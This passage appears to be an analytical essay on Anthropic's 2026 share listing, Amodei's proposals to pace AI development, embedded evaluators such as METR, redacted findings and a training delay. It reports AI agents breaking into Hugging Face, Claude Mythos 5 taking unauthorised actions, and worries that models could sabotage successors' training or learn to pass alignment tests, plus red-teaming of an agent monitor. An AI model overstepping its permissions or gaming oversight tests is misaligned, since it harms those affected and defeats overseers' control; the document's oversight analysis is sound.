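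Some early backers probably had another motive. Z Finance names the technology entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn among the funders associated with effective altruism, many of whose supporters fund AI safety because they think AI could destroy humanity. In *Anthropic's Elevator Problem*, Weinberg recalls Tallinn's remark that the people who will decide the world's future would "fit in an elevator". Someone who believes that may think it worthwhile to back a careful company. The belief is a weaker reason to buy the listed shares, since the founders can outvote everyone who holds them.

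Any mixture of these views could explain the offer price. Researchers could help tell the views apart by asking large buyers how likely they think a catastrophe is, when they expect it and how long they plan to hold the shares.

### Why a share price can't reflect extinction

An investor who fears that Anthropic will go bankrupt can protect herself by selling its shares and buying a government bond. This would not protect her if AI killed everyone, because the bond would be worthless too.

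Suppose that in ten years an Anthropic share will be worth $100 and a bond $50, provided humanity survives. The share is then worth twice as much as the bond. If there is a 10% chance of extinction, the average payoffs fall to $90 and $45, but the share is still worth twice as much. For any probability of extinction *p* below 100%, and payoffs *S* for the share and *B* for the bond,

(1 − *p*)*S* / (1 − *p*)*B* = *S* / *B*.

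The probability cancels out, so this comparison gives her no reason to prefer the bond, however frightened she is.

Pessimists can't correct the price by betting against the company either. They could borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less, but if they were right about extinction, they would never collect the profit. If the shares rose in the meantime, they would lose money. As Peck puts it, "Existential risk is hard to hedge", meaning that investors can't easily buy something that would make up for the loss.

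The cancellation is exact only when both investments pay out at the same time. If people came to expect a 1% chance of extinction every year, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates might rise by about one percentage point. That would reduce the price of all investments, especially those like Anthropic whose profits are mostly far in the future. The warnings could in principle affect share prices this way, but inflation and government borrowing also move interest rates, and nobody could isolate the warnings' effect on one company's share price.

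A share price also understates disasters that people survive. Stockholders can lose their investment but don't have to pay for damage beyond that. If Anthropic were worth $2.2 trillion and its models caused $5 trillion in damage, stockholders would lose at most $2.2 trillion, and other people would bear the rest. Direct Message News argues more broadly that investors can buy the upside, but "nobody can buy out of the downside". Senator Elizabeth Warren worried about people who might bear the risk without choosing it, and asked regulators to protect Americans' retirement savings if the listing went badly.

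### Why a slowdown can be priced

A slowdown is different because investors would still be alive to bear the loss. Suppose an agreement between AI companies would delay all of Anthropic's profits by a year, and investors want a 10% annual return. An $83 share would lose about 9% of its value, falling to about $75. If investors thought the agreement had a one in four chance of happening, they would pay about 2% less for the share today. They can make similar estimates for a government stake in the company or an accident like CrowdStrike's.

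The real effect could be larger, because Anthropic's existing computing bills would stay the same. It could also be smaller if rivals slowed down too and Anthropic needed fewer new chips. OpenAI's finance chief had said that slower releases wouldn't hurt her company's revenue growth. Investors who agreed would hardly lower the price.

Anthropic was not yet listed when Amodei published his September essay, so it had no public share price to move. On 30 November, a trading day, he published an essay disclosing a delay to some training. Four days later the shares were about 45% above the offer price, so investors evidently did not think the delay would ruin the company. A better test would compare Anthropic's shares with those of other AI companies in the hours after publication, because news about the whole industry affects them all. Even if the price held steady, investors might believe either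 that Anthropic can slow down without much financial harm or that it won't slow down much.

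## What has Anthropic done since the September essay?

Anthropic kept its one unilateral promise within five weeks by letting outside evaluators into the company, though it can remove evidence from what they publish. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei did not promise in September. But it released new models while selling its shares, and the evaluators estimated that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

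### Evaluators inside the company

On 18 September, six days after the essay, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from the inside. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, trying to make the models misbehave, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it benefits when they trust the models.

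On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that Amodei had named in September as a possible evaluator. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into.

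Evaluators who test only a finished model can miss what happened during its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. A model could also do damage while only the company's staff are using it, such as by interfering with the training of its successor. An evaluator inside the company can check how staff monitor the model at that stage. Apollo has an interest in making this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the break-in supports the argument.

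Anthropic's promise built on work that had already begun. METR had reviewed several of the company's risk reports since 2025, and in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring. The first long assessment from inside the company ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That assessment had been under way for a month when Amodei published his essay.

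### What METR found

METR published two reports from that assessment on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. In the main one, METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that speed came from AI. Its staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate relies on an index of scores from many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

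METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause it. The estimate partly supports Amodei's September claim that AI was speeding up its own development. But METR measured the change from October 2025 and thought other factors had probably contributed at first, so its estimate doesn't confirm the jump Amodei dated to the summer.

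AP (2026) reported the finding under a headline that contrasted Anthropic's acceleration with calls for a slowdown. The contrast is fair, but most of the year METR studied came before the essay, so the estimate can't show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards. The finding was also fairly comfortable to publish during a share sale, because an investor could read "twice as fast" as good news, which would be harder with a report that Claude had deceived its testers.

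The other report, less comfortable for Anthropic, reviewed a risk report that the company had published in August, which estimated that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than two. METR also read the private version, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

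METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Giving METR access had a real benefit, because the public would not have learned from Anthropic's own report how close this judgment was.

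### What Anthropic held back

The evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported in October, but the company kept the right to remove any non-public information from METR's reports.

Anthropic used that right extensively. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding research back. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they still have to take METR's word for the main estimate.

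Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company that wants AI development to slow down could reasonably keep such information secret, but any company would also keep it from its competitors. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more without seeing the evidence.

Another decision is harder to explain as protection against rivals. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a check METR had planned of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion, so Anthropic wasn't hiding a bad result. But Anthropic had said in September that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in a sample week, and the check could have helped outsiders judge that figure.

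Karpf had cited Gyges's doubts about METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quoted the nonprofit's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He wrote that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

Both sides could cite the assessment. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and it openly criticised the redactions. But it assigned the equivalent of only two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks to assess a company with more than 5,000 employees. One member of the team had also discussed a job with Anthropic before or during the work, received an offer and declined it. METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. Karpf had predicted in September that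 evaluators would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and a related case became public less than two months later.

It is also unclear how secure the evaluators' position is. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic invited the evaluators voluntarily, so it can presumably ask them to leave. The dropped check shows that it can also narrow their work while they are there. The company concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

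### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, would make much of this compulsory. Amodei proposes five principles for federal legislation:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or starts using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would also test the models.
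3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outside experts roughly the access its employees have.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

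In June, Amodei asked for the government to be able to block releases. He now wants it to be able to block training and internal use as well, under a defined procedure that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions. That would cover the internal use that Hubinger worried about in September.

The waiting period would also restrict Anthropic's use of its newest models to develop better ones, which its prospectus treats as essential to its business. If the company finished a much better model on 1 March, under a 90-day rule its researchers would have to wait until 30 May to use it to make future models more capable. If the rule covered only models that go beyond the best existing one, it would restrict the leading company most, and Anthropic was leading when Amodei proposed it. That makes it harder to argue that he supports only rules that protect Anthropic's lead.

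Amodei's position on state laws also weakens the charge of regulatory capture. Large companies often want a federal law that overrides stricter state ones, because a single standard is cheaper to follow. Amodei wants the federal rules to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. He also opposes letting a company escape lawsuits by showing it complied with the law. Karpf's preferred approach in September was to hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause. Amodei accepts that liability but thinks it can't ensure safety without regulation.

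Mowshowitz strongly agrees with Amodei on both points and supports three bills that Amodei backs for restraining China's AI development. He is more critical of the essay's opening, where he thinks Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly. He writes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects, but he doesn't think the same approach will be enough for superintelligence.

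Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes a related criticism in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he concludes the two countries would probably need an agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

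They also disagree about how to slow down. Lifland would limit the computing power companies use for AI research, which inspectors could measure. Amodei's thresholds depend on whether safety has improved enough, which companies and officials could argue about for months. Lifland still supports letting the government block models, because he trusts companies less to weigh the risks of their own work.

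### What Anthropic is doing without a law

Amodei presented several voluntary actions as first steps towards these principles, which Anthropic hopes to formalise over time. Lotz lists the embedded evaluators and pauses in model launches, as well as two new measures, a waiting period and a delay in training. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, reads the essay as also saying Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work.

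As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait about four to six times as long. Because its rivals don't have to wait, Anthropic has a reason to choose a shorter period than it would accept if everyone had to follow the rule.

Even a two-week waiting period could matter. Lifland estimates that if companies observed one throughout a rapid acceleration of AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are median results from a model with very uncertain inputs, and he assumes that the rule applies to every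 small improvement. If Anthropic decides for itself which models advance the frontier, it could exempt many of them.

### The delayed model

The training delay is the most concrete sign so far that Anthropic will slow down without its rivals. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". He didn't name the model in that passage, but described it as part of the next generation.

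Anthropic had decided that training this generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It delayed the training mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, nor had any credible concern that one had occurred. According to Lotz, Amodei added that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary.

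In this respect the delay differs from Anthropic's earlier pause, which came before Amodei's first essay and responded to something that had already gone wrong. Nolan (2026) reported on 2 September in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

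Anthropic did not have to follow a fixed rule in either case, because the policy it loosened in February allows what Semafor called more flexible responses. So Anthropic itself set the higher standard for its next model and will decide whether the model has met it in January.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be half its lead. But Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic didn't stop its other research, so its staff can keep improving their methods and existing models during the delay. The model they begin training in January may therefore be better than the one they would have begun in November.

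Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei was assessing what Anthropic might lose to its rivals, while Lifland was assessing how much safer everyone else would be. A company can give up a good part of its lead and barely slow the field, because its rivals keep working. Anthropic usually makes this argument against acting alone, and Lifland's estimate supports it.

Another LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the delay was a real sacrifice, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Jacob Young replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that someone inside Anthropic would probably expose it if it were false.

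Embedded evaluators could answer part of the question by checking the original schedule and how the company is using its chips in the meantime. They would find it much harder to judge whether the model's alignment is good enough by January. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but a model may simply have learned in training to do well on them.

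### What did investors know?

The public learned of the delay on 30 November, 11 days after trading began. In his account, Amodei said only that Anthropic had made the decision "recently", and he didn't say whether the company had told investors. So it's unclear whether people buying the shares knew about the delay, or whether Anthropic withheld the news from them.

The dates don't establish whether Anthropic decided on the delay before or after the listing. If the delay is exactly six weeks and ends in January, the training was originally planned for 20 November, the day after trading began, or later. Anthropic could still have decided before the listing to postpone it. Amodei wrote "at least six weeks", so the original date could also have been earlier in November.

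The date of the decision matters because the registration statement took effect on 18 November. If Anthropic had decided by then, buyers might argue that the statement left out something they needed to know. They would also have to show that the delay was important to a reasonable investor. If Anthropic decided afterwards, the statement could hardly have mentioned it.

Amodei didn't estimate the cost of the delay in the passage announcing it. By a rough calculation, if the delay postponed all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks and investors wanted a 10% annual return, an $83 share would lose about 1% of its value, which is about $16 billion for the whole company. The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep selling its current models and use the chips for other work. A 1% change would also have been hard to notice in a share that rose 17% on its first day.

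Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Investors who read it the same way could still have been surprised by the delay because, although it was short, Anthropic had acted alone.

### New models during the share sale

Anthropic kept releasing models throughout the offering. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and METR published a summary of its tests on the model the same day. On 9 November, ten days before the listing, Anthropic announced two more in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

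The November release came one day before Anthropic set the price range for its shares. The new model was useful publicity, but Anthropic had told investors that it releases models continuously, so the timing may not have been deliberate. Amodei also had not promised to release fewer models, and progress would still seem fast under his definition of pacing.

The two releases came seven weeks apart, not much longer than the training delay. The delay could not have affected either release, because models finish pretraining long before customers can use them. Any gap it causes in Anthropic's releases will appear in 2027.

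Anthropic was also giving Claude more of its research. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it would be too high if they overrated their contribution. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Both findings can be right if Claude leads many smaller projects and people direct the crucial ones.

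The increase happened before Amodei's essay and was part of his reason for writing it. It also shows how quickly the situation he wants to control can change. If Claude's share grew by the same amount again in the six months after August, Claude would be leading about half the company's research by February 2027, one month after the delayed training is due to start.

### Washington, China and OpenAI

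The rest of Amodei's plan depends on governments and rivals, which have taken some small steps. By mid-October Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord makes it more awkward for Anthropic to dismiss its evaluators, because doing so would now break a pledge to the White House as well as its own promise. Having evaluators also puts Anthropic at less of a disadvantage now that other companies have made the same pledge.

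But the pledge is vague enough that a company could hire an auditor to visit twice a year and say it had complied, without giving anyone a desk or access to its internal tools. Outside evaluation is also only the first part of Amodei's plan, and it doesn't limit how fast a company improves its models.

Amodei welcomed the White House's move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials could use the hotline to explain that the break-in was an accident, not an attack. Neither country would have to slow its AI development. Amodei still wants to keep export controls on China while the two governments cooperate on safety.

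OpenAI has moved in a similar direction to Anthropic. Cotra noted in September that both companies had reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. OpenAI also let one researcher from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spend three weeks attacking the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The researchers found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

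This is more than OpenAI offered on the day of Amodei's first essay, when Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised independent evaluators. Still, each company chose how much to slow down and can speed up again at any time. Neither can count on the other to wait, which is the problem Amodei's second step was meant to solve. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions on AI are growing in Washington and that the balance of power there is about to shift. Amodei timed his legislative proposals well if he wants the new Congress to consider them.

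### Has Anthropic given up revenue for its mission?

Amodei claimed in the second essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. He gave no examples alongside the claim but linked to one of his posts on X. Some well-known decisions fit the claim. In 2022 Anthropic kept the first version of Claude for research, and OpenAI reached the public first with ChatGPT. In 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, and it risked government business by refusing to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose.

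The exact cost of these decisions is unknown because nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned otherwise. Holding back the first Claude may have cost the most, since ChatGPT became the product most people associate with AI. But Anthropic was then a small research company with no customers to lose and no public stockholders.

The summer pause may be one of the cases in which Mowshowitz says Anthropic's hand was forced. After Claude took unauthorised actions, Anthropic would have struggled to justify training similar models before investigating the cause. If Amodei's account is accurate, nothing comparable forced the company to delay its next model in November, so that decision is better evidence of its priorities. Anthropic could also afford that decision more easily than any of the earlier ones, because it raised more than $100 billion that month.
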